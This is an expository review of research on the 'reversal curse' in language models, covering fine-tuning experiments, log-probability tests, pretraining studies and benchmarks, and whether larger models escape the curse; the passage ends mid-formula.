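# The Reversal Curse and Model Scale

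## What the reversal curse is and what it is not

The reversal curse is a failure of generalization in language models. A model that has learned a fact from sentences in one order often cannot produce that fact when a question reverses the order. One invented example is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." Anyone who has just read that sentence can say who Daphne Barrington is and who directed "A Journey Through Time". A language model trained on the sentence, along with many rewordings that keep the name in front, can often say who Barrington is, but when asked to name the director, it does about as well as random guessing.

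"Who is Daphne Barrington?" is a forward question because it gives the item that came first in the training text and asks for the one that followed. "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" is a reverse question because it gives the second item and asks for the first.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named the failure, and the Barrington sentence comes from its experiments. The failure appeared in both small and very large models, which is a good part of why people care about it. Language models have improved at most things as they have grown, and one interpretation is that bigger models learn what a sentence means and not just its wording. A model that knew what the Barrington sentence meant should have some chance of answering the reverse question. The strength of this argument depends on exactly what the curse is, and researchers have used the name rather loosely.

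### How a model takes in a fact

The models at issue are autoregressive, which means that they predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The probability that such a model gives to a whole text is the product of these predictions:

P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to turn the preceding text into a prediction, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Here, a model's scale means its number of parameters. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain that training on a fact of the form "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A. It does not directly train the model to predict A from a context that contains B,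 which the reverse question requires.

Training usually comes in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest, uses a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It is the natural tool for studying the curse because researchers can add facts that nobody had written down before and control the order in which they appear. A model can also use a fact that training never put into its parameters if the fact is available in context, meaning that it appears in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue.

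### The definition

Berglund and colleagues define the reversal curse for a model trained on sentences in which a name comes before a description. When the model is prompted with the description *d*, it shows the curse if the probability of the correct name, P(*n* | *d*), is not higher than that of a random name, P(*n*ᵣ | *d*).

This is a much stronger claim than "the model often answers wrongly". A wrong answer only shows that another name ranked higher. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training raised the probability the model gives "Daphne Barrington" after the description of her film from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The model would still answer wrongly nearly every time, but it would have learned something about the reverse direction, and one could reasonably hope that more data or a bigger model would lead it to the right answer. Under the definition, the model makes no partial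 progress of this kind. To look for such progress, Berglund and colleagues averaged the log-probability of the right name over ten description-first prompts and compared it with the same average for a random name. They detected no difference at any of four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family. With thirty facts per run, this test could miss a very slight gain, though a gain that small would hardly be useful.

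*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a simplified model trained only on forward facts gives the right answer to a reverse question exactly the same score as every wrong one.

Other papers define the curse more loosely. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found the concept "somewhat ambiguously defined" and proposed a general version, in which the model handles "a R b" well for some relation R but has difficulties or inaccuracies with "b R⁻¹ a", where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation (if R is "is the parent of", R⁻¹ is "is the child of"). Going beyond the verb "is" seems right, and Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) do much the same with "A has a feature B" in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. But a model that answered half of its reverse questions correctly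 would still have "difficulties or inaccuracies", and it would not meet Berglund and colleagues' definition. An experiment that reports only accuracy can show a gap between the two directions, but not that the model learned nothing in reverse.

A fair test also needs a strict reversal, meaning a reverse question that no other trained fact helps to answer. If the training data also held a review that began "'A Journey Through Time', directed by Daphne Barrington", asking who directed the film would be an ordinary forward question. Fictitious facts help here because nothing about the name "Daphne Barrington" hints at a film. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, generated the names and descriptions, and the experimenters paired them at random to avoid clashes and leaks from pretraining.

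### Four things it is easily taken for

Models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this with the same names and descriptions, giving the model each statement along with three worked examples and asking a question that required reversing it. GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions at 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The smallest version, with 350 million, scored 100% on statements that began with the name and 96.67%, or one miss in thirty, on those that began with the description. This was an easy test, because the prompt contained both the answer and demonstrations of the task. But the same family of models showed no trace of the reverse fact when the statement was in the parameters and not in the prompt, so an inability to reverse a sentence cannot be the explanation. Jeon and colleagues make the same distinction and extend it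 to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They argue that such reasoning can rearrange evidence that is already available, but does not guarantee that a reverse question will retrieve the evidence from the parameters.

A chat model that will not name somebody's son may have learned to be careful about private individuals, which is different from the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues raise this worry about their own questions to GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents, where it could name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son. OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold personal information, and the model may apply that training too broadly. Their prompt also offered "I don't know" as an acceptable reply. As a check, they tested versions of Meta's Llama-1 models that had no such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Refusal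 is less of a worry in the fine-tuning tests, where the experimenters could measure the probability the model gave to the right name, even if it would have refused to write it.

The reversal curse also differs from sensitivity to wording, in which a language model can answer a question correctly in one phrasing and incorrectly in another. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly different prompt might have raised GPT-4's score on the celebrity questions. To guard against this problem with the fictitious facts, they tested each one with ten phrasings that were not in the training data, such as "Often referred to as" followed by the description. These phrasings often worked when they kept the trained order but almost never when they reversed it, whereas sensitivity to wording would be expected to produce successes and failures in both directions.

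Finally, some reversals are logically invalid, and a model is right not to make them. All dogs are mammals, but it does not follow that all mammals are dogs. The shorthand "A is B" obscures this difference because it fits both "Barrington is the director of that film" and "a dog is a mammal". In the test data, each description belongs to exactly one person, so the reversal is valid. Jeon and colleagues warn that the shorthand can mislead, and they call the invalid step "over-reversal". This matters when judging a proposed fix, because a model that reversed every statement would do well on a reversal test but would also produce false statements such as "all mammals are dogs".

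### Hard cases

"Socrates is a man" uses "is" but does not state an identity. It gives Socrates a property he shares with billions of others, so reversing it gives no sensible question with "Socrates" as the one correct answer, and scoring a model on such a question would be meaningless. Comparing probabilities still provides a very weak test. After "One example of a man is", a model trained on a lot of text about Socrates should perhaps be slightly more likely to continue with "Socrates" than with a woman's name, but a failure to do so would not tell anyone much.

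Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) take a related objection much further in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*. Berglund and colleagues had written that if "A is B" is true, then "B is A" follows because identity is symmetric. Weissweiler and colleagues reply that this holds in logic but rarely in natural language. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something quite different from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness." "Night and day" suggests a stark contrast, while "day and night" suggests something relentless. A model trained on such language gets little evidence that order can be reversed without changing the meaning.

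This is a fair objection to the claim that the curse is a failure of logical deduction, but a weaker objection to the measurement. The test question is who directed the film, which has one answer. Answering it doesn't require swapping the ends of the Barrington sentence while keeping its emphasis. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to expect truly symmetric knowledge to be reversible. Berglund and colleagues call the deductive reading a simplification, because a model trained to predict what people write might deduce that a sentence is true and still not output it.

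They also make a statistical argument that doesn't rely on logic. People vary the order in which they put things, and those writing about a film, for example, sometimes mention the film first. So if a body of text contains "*n* is *d*", it is more likely to also contain "*d* is *n*" than a sentence that joins *d* to the wrong name. A good predictor of human text can learn from pretraining how often the two orders occur together, so it should raise the probability of the reversed sentence.

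Relations with several right answers cause a more practical problem. If a celebrity's mother has four children, a model asked to name one of them can answer correctly without naming the celebrity. In the celebrity test, Berglund and colleagues therefore asked each such question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. That helps, but the two directions remain unequal because "Who is the celebrity's mother?" has only one right answer.

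Jeon and colleagues devised a better test of whether the number of possible answers causes the failure. They fine-tuned one set of models on facts that ran from parent to child and another on facts that ran from child to parent, and accepted either parent where both were valid. If the number of possible answers were the cause, the same direction should be hard for both sets. Instead, each set did poorly in the direction it wasn't trained on. Qwen-2.5, an autoregressive model with 7 billion parameters, scored 89.9% in the trained direction and 0.5% in reverse after parent-to-child training, and 89.0% and 1.4% after child-to-parent training. The newer Qwen-3.5, with 4 billion parameters, scored 99.0% and 3.0% after parent-to-child training, and 100% and 1.0% after child-to-parent training. Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 15.9% in reverse after parent-to-child training and 6.9%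 after child-to-parent training. Those scores are poor but not zero, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether that model meets the strict definition.

Marriage is the clearest case because the relation is its own inverse. "Ann is married to Bo" and "Bo is married to Ann" state the same fact in the same words. There are no siblings to confuse the scoring, and a failure can't be blamed on the model lacking a word for the reverse relation. Although the fact is symmetric, training on the first sentence still teaches the model to produce "Bo" after "Ann" and not "Ann" after "Bo".

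In that case, the only direction is that of the text. In other cases, the text and the relation usually run in the same direction. Two results from Berglund and colleagues are evidence against the explanations that names are just hard to produce or that models handle some relations poorly in reverse. They trained the same models on facts about other invented celebrities with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The models could then easily give the name from the description, but could not give the description from the name.

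The other result separates text order from logical direction and shows that the curse follows text order. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on 1,100 instructions about how to answer questions, for example to answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". One dataset phrased every instruction as "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other as "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Both ask the model to give the answer when it sees the question, and only the word order differs. For 1,000 of the instructions, the data also included the finished question and answer as an example. The remaining 100 served as the test. When the question had come first in the instruction, all the models answered more than 80% correctly. When the answer had come first, all stayed below 7%, a score a model can reach by giving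 some answer from training that suits the topic.

### Human memory

People find some things harder backward too. Berglund and colleagues mention the alphabet and cite psychological studies of how people recall sequences. Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *How do we perform backward serial recall?*, timed adults repeating lists of spoken digits. Each further digit took about 0.49 seconds going forward and 0.83 going backward. Accuracy usually drops as well, but Norris and colleagues list several studies that found no overall difference, including three of the five that Berglund and colleagues cite for the difficulty of backward recall. A review by Donolato, Giofrè and Mammarella (2017), *Differences in Verbal and Visuospatial Forward and Backward Order Recall*, found that recall was consistently worse backward for words and digits but not for positions in space.

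A learned pair of words is more like a fact than a string of digits is, and people recall such pairs about equally well in either direction. In *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, Kahana had fifteen students study pairs of unrelated nouns, then prompted them with one word from each pair. They recalled the second word from the first with a probability of .569, and the first from the second with .565. Students who recalled a pair in one direction also tended to recall it in the other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the results of two tests of the same pair agreed at .91 when the tests ran in opposite directions and .88 when they ran in the same direction. The symmetry does not extend to longer material. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found a forward advantage even with triples.

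Kahana's students saw both words on the screen at once and knew that either could be the prompt, advantages that a model does not get. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, note that nearly all earlier demonstrations in humans had similar flaws. They put a one-second gap between the pictures to be linked and gave no reward for the reverse link. People still showed robust symmetry, which other animals rarely show.

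*Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically* (Popov, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) may describe the closest thing to a reversal curse in humans. Participants were tested repeatedly on the same word pairs, with the direction switched each time. With unrelated words, practice in one direction helped the other. With related words, such as "hunter" and "forest", people improved only from one test to the next in the same direction, as if they held two separate links. A director and her film are arguably more like a related pair than an unrelated one. But participants could recall the related pairs in both directions, and the first switch did not hurt their recall, so only the benefit of practice failed to transfer.

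## Fine-tuning tests from 350 million to 175 billion parameters

Most of what is known about the reversal curse and model size comes from tests in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities. They used four versions of the model, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 500 times the size of the smallest, so the tests would probably have shown an improvement if size alone helped a model get from "A is B" to "B is A".

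### Experiment 1

The training data had three parts, each covering about thirty people. The name always came before the description in the first part, as in the Barrington sentence, and always after it in the second. The third part gave every fact in both orders, in separate documents, and served only as a hint to the models that facts in this dataset can run either way. A model that learned this pattern could have applied it to the other sixty people, whose facts it had seen in only one order.

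Each fact was written in thirty wordings. The two one-order parts held 900 documents each and the two-order part held 1,800, for a total of 3,600. Every document was one short sentence about one person. Each model was trained on the whole set ten times, and so on each test fact 300 times, always in the same order.

Each group of thirty people had 300 test prompts, ten phrasings per fact. Berglund and colleagues took the model's most likely answer and counted it only if it matched exactly. When training had put the description first, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the right name for 96.7% of the forward prompts. When training had put the name first, it gave the right description for 50.0%. The second figure understates the model's performance, since a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. On reverse prompts, the same model gave the right name 0.0% of the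 time and the right description 0.1% of the time, or about one success over three runs of 300 prompts.

A model that scores zero may still have a true success rate above zero. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tries, the chance that it fails every time is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. With 300 independent tries, the limit is about 1%. But the ten phrasings of each question aren't independent, because a model with no link from the film to Barrington will presumably fail on all ten. If only the thirty facts count as independent, the limit is about 10%. The right figure is somewhere between the two, and repeating the run three times doesn't lower it much, because every run used the same facts. So the test could have missed a model able to reverse one fact in twenty, but it is very unlikely to have missed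 one able to reverse a quarter of them.

Zero is also below chance. Picking at random from the thirty correct names would score 3.3%, or about ten right answers in 300. The model must have been answering with something else, and a replication on a newer model, described below, shows what that probably was.

### The log-probabilities

A model could make partial progress while its accuracy stayed at zero, so Berglund and colleagues also compared log-probabilities. They did this for three runs at each model size, using the thirty people whose names came before their descriptions in training.

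| Model size | Right name | Random name | Difference | *p* (t-test) | *p* (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | −10.69 | −10.54 | −0.15 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 350M | −10.71 | −10.28 | −0.43 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 350M | −11.12 | −10.15 | −0.97 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 1.3B | −10.31 | −9.32 | −0.99 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 1.3B | −9.93 | −9.65 | −0.28 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 1.3B | −11.43 | −10.98 | −0.45 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
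| 6.7B | −10.41 | −9.61 | −0.80 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 6.7B | −10.56 | −10.00 | −0.56 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 6.7B | −10.20 | −9.26 | −0.94 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 175B | −10.47 | −10.28 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 175B | −19.49 | −18.79 | −0.70 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 175B | −10.87 | −11.15 | +0.28 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

A natural log-probability of −10 corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. The *p*-values give the chance of a difference at least this large if the right and random names were equally likely, and by convention a result is significant below 0.05. The t-test compares the averages, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distributions. Neither test gives a significant result in any of the twelve runs, and the difference with the lowest *p*-value, 0.07, favors the random names.

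The right name scored below the random one in eleven of the twelve runs. Twelve tosses of a fair coin come out that lopsided about six times in a thousand, but the runs are not independent, so this does not establish that training made the right names less likely. The runs share the same thirty facts, and if some of the right names were harder for a language model to produce than the random names they were compared with, the right names would tend to score lower in every run. The random names also came from the fine-tuning data. If a few of them belonged to people whose descriptions had come first, the model had been trained to produce those names after a description, which would raise the random names' average score.

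The *p*-values imply that, in ten of the twelve runs, the difference would have had to reach between 1.0 and 1.4 units to be significant in the t-test. That corresponds to the right name being about three or four times as likely as the random one. The tests would probably have missed a model that only doubled the chance of the right name. The evidence for "no progress at all" is therefore a bit weaker than the flat result suggests, although a model that tripled a chance of one in 22,000 would still be very unlikely to give the right name.

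There isn't much of a trend with size either. The average differences are −0.52, −0.57, −0.77 and −0.20 from the smallest model to the largest. The 175-billion-parameter model's average is the closest to zero, but this isn't good evidence of an improvement, because its three runs range from −0.70 to +0.28, and one of them gave both names a probability thousands of times lower than the other two did.

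### Settings, more data and another way of training

The odd run at 175 billion parameters highlights a weakness in the design. Berglund and colleagues tried twenty combinations of batch size (how many documents go into each fine-tuning update) and learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) on the 350-million-parameter model, then used the best one for every size. Models of different sizes often need different settings, so a sceptic could argue that the largest GPT-3 might have done better with settings chosen for it.

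That objection has some force, but less than it first seems. The largest model clearly learned the facts, since it recalled 96.7% of the names in the forward direction. When the researchers varied the settings on smaller models, reverse accuracy stayed near zero in all twenty combinations at 350 million parameters and all twelve on Llama-1 with 7 billion. Nobody checked whether a gentler way of training a 175-billion-parameter model would have produced a different result.

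In Experiment 3, which used instructions such as "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", the researchers searched for good settings separately for Llama-1 at 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, then trained each size for twenty passes with five random seeds. Accuracy on the answer-first instructions fluctuated between 0% and 7% and did not improve with longer training, so reversal failed even with settings chosen for each model. But the largest of these models is only about four times the size of the smallest, and the experiment that covered a wide range of sizes used only one set of settings.

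A larger dataset did not help. With a hundred people in each part and a hundred wordings of each fact, the training set grew from 3,600 documents to 40,000. After one run on this set, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 recalled 99.9% of names in the forward direction and nothing in reverse. Because the test used a hundred facts instead of thirty, the cautious upper limit on the model's true success rate in reverse drops from about 10% to 3%. Its recall of descriptions fell to 9.8%, perhaps because it had seen so many wordings that it rarely reproduced the expected one exactly. If the smallest model can recall 99.9% of names in the forward direction, it can't have failed at reversal because it lacked room to store the facts.

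Berglund and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which trains a few vectors placed in front of the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They used Llama-1 with 7 billion parameters and thirty wordings of a single fact, the Barrington one. Across ten runs, the model predicted new wordings well when the name came first. But it predicted "Daphne Barrington" about as poorly after her own description as after someone else's.

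None of this addresses the artificial nature of the documents. A real director's name appears in reviews, cast lists and interviews, at the start of some sentences and the end of others. Barrington's name appeared only at the start of short sentences that all said the same thing. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model might generalize differently about facts that GPT-4 made up. A model could conceivably learn such names as the opening words of a formula rather than as the names of people it might be asked about.

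### Models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning itself might also be the cause, since it adds a few facts to a model that has already finished most of its learning. Pretraining might store facts more flexibly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on invented biographies. Their basic dataset covers 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Each biography has six sentences and opens with the person's name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

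The models were trained on biographies of all 100,000 people. For half of the people, the training data also included reverse questions and their answers, such as who was born on a certain date in a certain city. The models were then tested on the same kinds of questions about the other half. This gave the models far more help than the celebrity experiment did, because 50,000 people served as examples of reversal instead of thirty.

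Accuracy was still near zero on all ten kinds of reverse question. Some of these questions are unfair on their own because, for example, a birth date often fits more than one person. But the easiest question gives all six attributes and asks only for a first name, and the models failed it too. Including the questions in pretraining from the start, rather than adding them afterward, made no difference. Giving each person five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled didn't help either.

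Allen-Zhu and Li ran a control that rules out a problem with the questions. In some versions of the dataset, they moved the name to a later sentence or to the very end of the biography, so that some or all of the attributes came first. The questions then no longer reversed the order of the text, and accuracy rose. A model could therefore answer them once it had read the facts in that order.

Allen-Zhu and Li then repeated the test with larger models of three designs (GPT-2, Llama and Mistral) and with datasets of up to five million people, whose biographies could each be worded in billions of ways. The results were almost identical. In the abstract and conclusion, they describe the limitation as holding regardless of model size, but the evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. The largest of these models was about 5.5 times the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters,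 so it had somewhere near 700 million. For anything bigger, they rely on tests of finished chat models. GPT-4, for instance, gave the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the preceding sentence 0.8% of the time. They describe such tests as illustrations only, since nobody outside OpenAI can check what GPT-4 was trained on.

This work is therefore indirect evidence about the effect of size. It shows that the curse does not depend on fine-tuning, and that neither a huge number of wordings nor thousands of examples of reversal removes it. Limited evidence from experiments on much smaller transformers (the type of network behind all these models) is consistent with this. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reports that the curse persists when a much shorter vector represents each token.

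Ordinary transformers do learn to reverse facts in one setting, and size does not matter much there either. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) replaced names with single symbols, so that each person and each relation had its own learned vector and the model never had to read or spell a name. They trained the model on one group of facts in both directions and another group in only one direction, then tested it on the missing direction. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

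Giving the model more examples of reversal helped, but giving it more layers did not. With 2,500 people or things in the two-way group, models with one layer and eighteen layers both scored 0.823. With 100,000, they scored 0.964 and 0.975 respectively. The results for six and twelve layers show no steady pattern either.

This result is evidence against the strongest claims on both sides. A transformer trained to predict what comes next can reverse facts, since a one-layer model does so when given them in this tidy form, but the form of the input made the difference. When Wang and Sun went back to names made of tokens and built a modified model that could partly reverse them, adding layers made its performance worse.

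### Newer models and related facts

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the celebrity test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model newer than GPT-3 and Llama-1. They used the original facts but scored the answers as multiple choice, comparing the probability of the right name with those of three wrong ones. Before fine-tuning, the model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. After fine-tuning on the forward facts, it scored close to zero.

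A model that had learned nothing in reverse should have scored 25% by guessing, so this result needs another explanation. Lampinen and colleagues traced it to the names the model favored. Some celebrities had appeared in both orders during training, which taught the model to produce their names after a description. The people in the test had appeared only with their names first. The tuned model chose a name it had learned to output, whatever the description. The same bias would explain why GPT-3 did worse than guessing in 2023.

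A score of zero could then have two explanations. A model may have no link from the film to Barrington, or it may have a weak link that is outweighed by its bias toward names it has often produced. If this bias were the only cause, the reversal curse would be a much shallower problem, and a little training on writing the names would largely fix it.

It does not seem to be the full explanation. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to output the celebrities' names without any description, but plain fine-tuning still failed on the reverse questions, even with sixteen attempts at each. Results from Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies also suggest this. The first names came from a pool of only 400, so each belonged to roughly 125 of the 50,000 people in the trained half. The models had practised producing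 every first name needed for the test, in answer to the same kind of question, and still could not tell which one was right.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested reversal on comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model chose between two versions of the reversed sentence, one with "less" and one with "more". Both versions contain the same two names, so a preference for familiar names wouldn't favor either one. Giving the model the training facts in its prompt still worked better than fine-tuning on them, though by a smaller margin than with the celebrities. The margin may be smaller partly because nonsense words make it harder for a model to use a long prompt. Performance with the facts in the prompt also dropped when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

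Their most interesting result is that fine-tuning alone did produce reversals at a rate above chance on a more structured dataset. The dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects, arranged in a real-world hierarchy, with mammals above dogs, for example. Every noun, verb and adjective is an invented word, so "gruds" stands for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. The facts are spread over 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles. The wrong answers in the test were hard to spot because each was true of something else in the dataset.

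The reversal curse probably still holds here, at least in the strict sense. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model reached the answers through other facts. Suppose training includes "birds include eagles" and the test asks what eagles are. If another article mentions that eagles have wings, a model that associates wings with birds can answer without reversing the original sentence. They note that this could work by loose association and need not involve logic. The model can't do this for the invented celebrities, because nothing else in the data connects Barrington with her film. A set of related articles may also help because most category names will come late in at least one sentence, which gives the model practice at producing them.

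Chaudhry and colleagues later used a simplified version of the same dataset to score strict reversals separately from the rest, and found the strict ones much harder. This helps explain the 2025 result, which combined the two. It also suggests that reverse accuracy on ordinary knowledge could be a misleading way to judge larger models. Training on more text exposes a model to more facts relevant to any given person, so its score could rise steadily while its ability to reverse an isolated fact stayed the same.

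Tests on current models have mostly reproduced the failure. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, on several sets of new facts, including the celebrities. They gave it many of the facts in both directions to teach it that the relations were reversible, but with ordinary next-token training, its accuracy on the remaining reversals was near zero. On the same celebrity facts, BERT-Large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters that learns by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, reached 86.4%. In this comparison, at least, the training method mattered far more than the number of parameters. The low reverse scores that Jeon and colleagues found for Qwen-3.5 are consistent with this.

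No recent study repeats the original comparison across sizes with newer models. The newer models whose size is public have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of these studies test one size from each family. Lampinen and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Flash with a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version and found that adding rewritten training data improved generalization in both. But they used the structured dataset, where related facts can substitute for a real reversal, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether the larger model was any less subject to the curse. Above 8 billion parameters, the evidence on strict reversals still comes from Llama-1, the largest GPT-3, and Gemini models whose size Google has not disclosed.

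## The direction gap in facts learned during pretraining

The researchers who ran the fine-tuning tests wrote every training sentence, so they knew which name came first. Nobody outside OpenAI knows this about a deployed model like GPT-5, and text from the internet often gives a fact in both orders. Berglund and colleagues give the example of a passage that says Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space and then continues "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova later became" a prominent Communist. For a model trained on both sentences, "Who was the first woman in space?" is an ordinary forward question.

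The more often a fact is mentioned, the more likely it is to appear in the reverse order at least once. If each mention independently has a probability *q* of putting the second item first, the chance that *k* mentions never do so is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With a made-up *q* of 10%, a fact with two mentions has an 81% chance of never appearing in the reverse order, while a fact with fifty mentions has a chance of about 0.5%. Training on more text can therefore raise a model's reverse score this way, as well as by supplying related facts. A larger model might also retain a reversed sentence from its training text that a smaller model would not. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the most common facts probably appear online in both directions, which may be why the curse was hard to notice at first.

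A model can also recover an earlier item from text that never states the fact in reverse. In *RECALL*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on sequences of four numbers that ended with the number they began with, such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Given 264, the model produced 79 and then 155, the number that came just before 264 in training. Both steps followed the training order, and accuracy reached 100%. Repeated phrases in ordinary text, such as a song's title or the subject of an encyclopedia article, could work the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li describe a similar method in GPT-4, which could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. They attribute this to the many online Bibles that print numbers both before and after the verses.

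Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because the model may never have learned the fact. The most informative tests of deployed models therefore cover each fact in both directions.

### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 by asking it for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each of these parents. For 33% of the pairs, GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once in ten tries.

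The 79% and 33% figures are often quoted side by side, but they have different denominators. The 79% is a share of all the questions about parents, of which there must have been about 2,000, while the 33% covers only the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had already succeeded in the forward direction. GPT-4 therefore succeeded in reverse on about 519 pairs, or 26% of the original 2,000. Nobody asked the reverse question about the 427 or so pairs it had failed in the forward direction, so the reverse rate for the full set could be anywhere between 26% and 47%, which is still far below 79%.

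On the 1,573 pairs, the model scores 100% in one direction and 33% in reverse. This exaggerates the gap because the pairs were chosen for being answered correctly in the first direction. Allowing ten tries, on the other hand, raises the reverse score. The paper also gives 28% for GPT-4, which seems to be the average success rate over the tries.

The test on Llama-1 base models helps with the selection problem as well as with refusals, because Llama-1 was not used to choose the pairs. But for these models, Berglund and colleagues measured the probability of the correct completion, which counts a sibling's name as a miss. If a model assigns equal probability to each of a parent's four children, the celebrity's name can get at most 25%. The ten tries given to GPT-4 reduce this problem, but the Llama-1 test had no equivalent.

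Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative. They suspect the gap exists because few texts name the parent before the child. Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example, presumably appears in print mostly as the mother of Tom Cruise, in sentences about him. If that is the explanation, the gap should be largest when one person is much more famous than the other and disappear when both are famous.

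### Famous names and rare ones

He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, found this pattern in OLMo 2, a family of models from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 publishes its training text, so they could count how often each name occurs in an 11-terabyte collection. They chose relations that are their own inverse, such as marriage, and asked the model to confirm each fact in both orders. In one case, the 13-billion-parameter version confirmed that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

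The first test used about a thousand marriages in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other no more than 1,000. The version with 32 billion parameters recognized 70.9% of these marriages when the famous name came first and 45.0% when the rare name did. This gap of 26 points fell to 18 when the rarer name had 1,000 to 10,000 mentions, and to 9 when it had 10,000 to 100,000. For 700 marriages between two people with very common names, the scores were 66.6% and 67.3%, not a significant difference. Questions about siblings showed the same pattern with smaller gaps, while questions about which places border each other showed little gap at any level of fame.

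This fits the explanation that Berglund and colleagues proposed but leaves a step unproven. He and colleagues conjecture that famous people are more often the subject of a sentence, and so come first, but they counted names, not the sentences that state each marriage. The facts in the test were also all true, and the model got credit if it said yes to any of up to 36 combinations of alternative names. A model more willing to agree with sentences that open with a famous name would produce the same gap.

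The gap was smaller in the larger model. For the marriages with the greatest difference in fame, the 13-billion-parameter model was about 2.3 times as likely to recognize the fact when the famous name came first as when it came second. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the ratio was about 1.6. This comparison covers only two models and one relation, and such ratios tend to fall as overall accuracy rises.

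### WikiProfile

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison. It introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each, and uses it to collect more than four million answers from thirteen Google and OpenAI models. A model may get a fact wrong because the fact isn't encoded in its parameters (the "empty shelf" of the title) or because the fact is encoded but the model can't recall it when asked (the "lost key").

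One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model has to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article from the point where Paterson's name should appear. The other gives the same context but ends by asking for the bassist's name. The idea is that a model that has stored the fact should be able to produce it in a context similar to the one where it learned it.

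Four more questions test recall without the article. Two forward questions ask who the bassist was, and two reverse questions ask which band he helped to form. In each direction, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is worded as an ordinary user would type it. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times. If *c* answers were correct and *i* were incorrect, the grade was

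g = c / (c + i)

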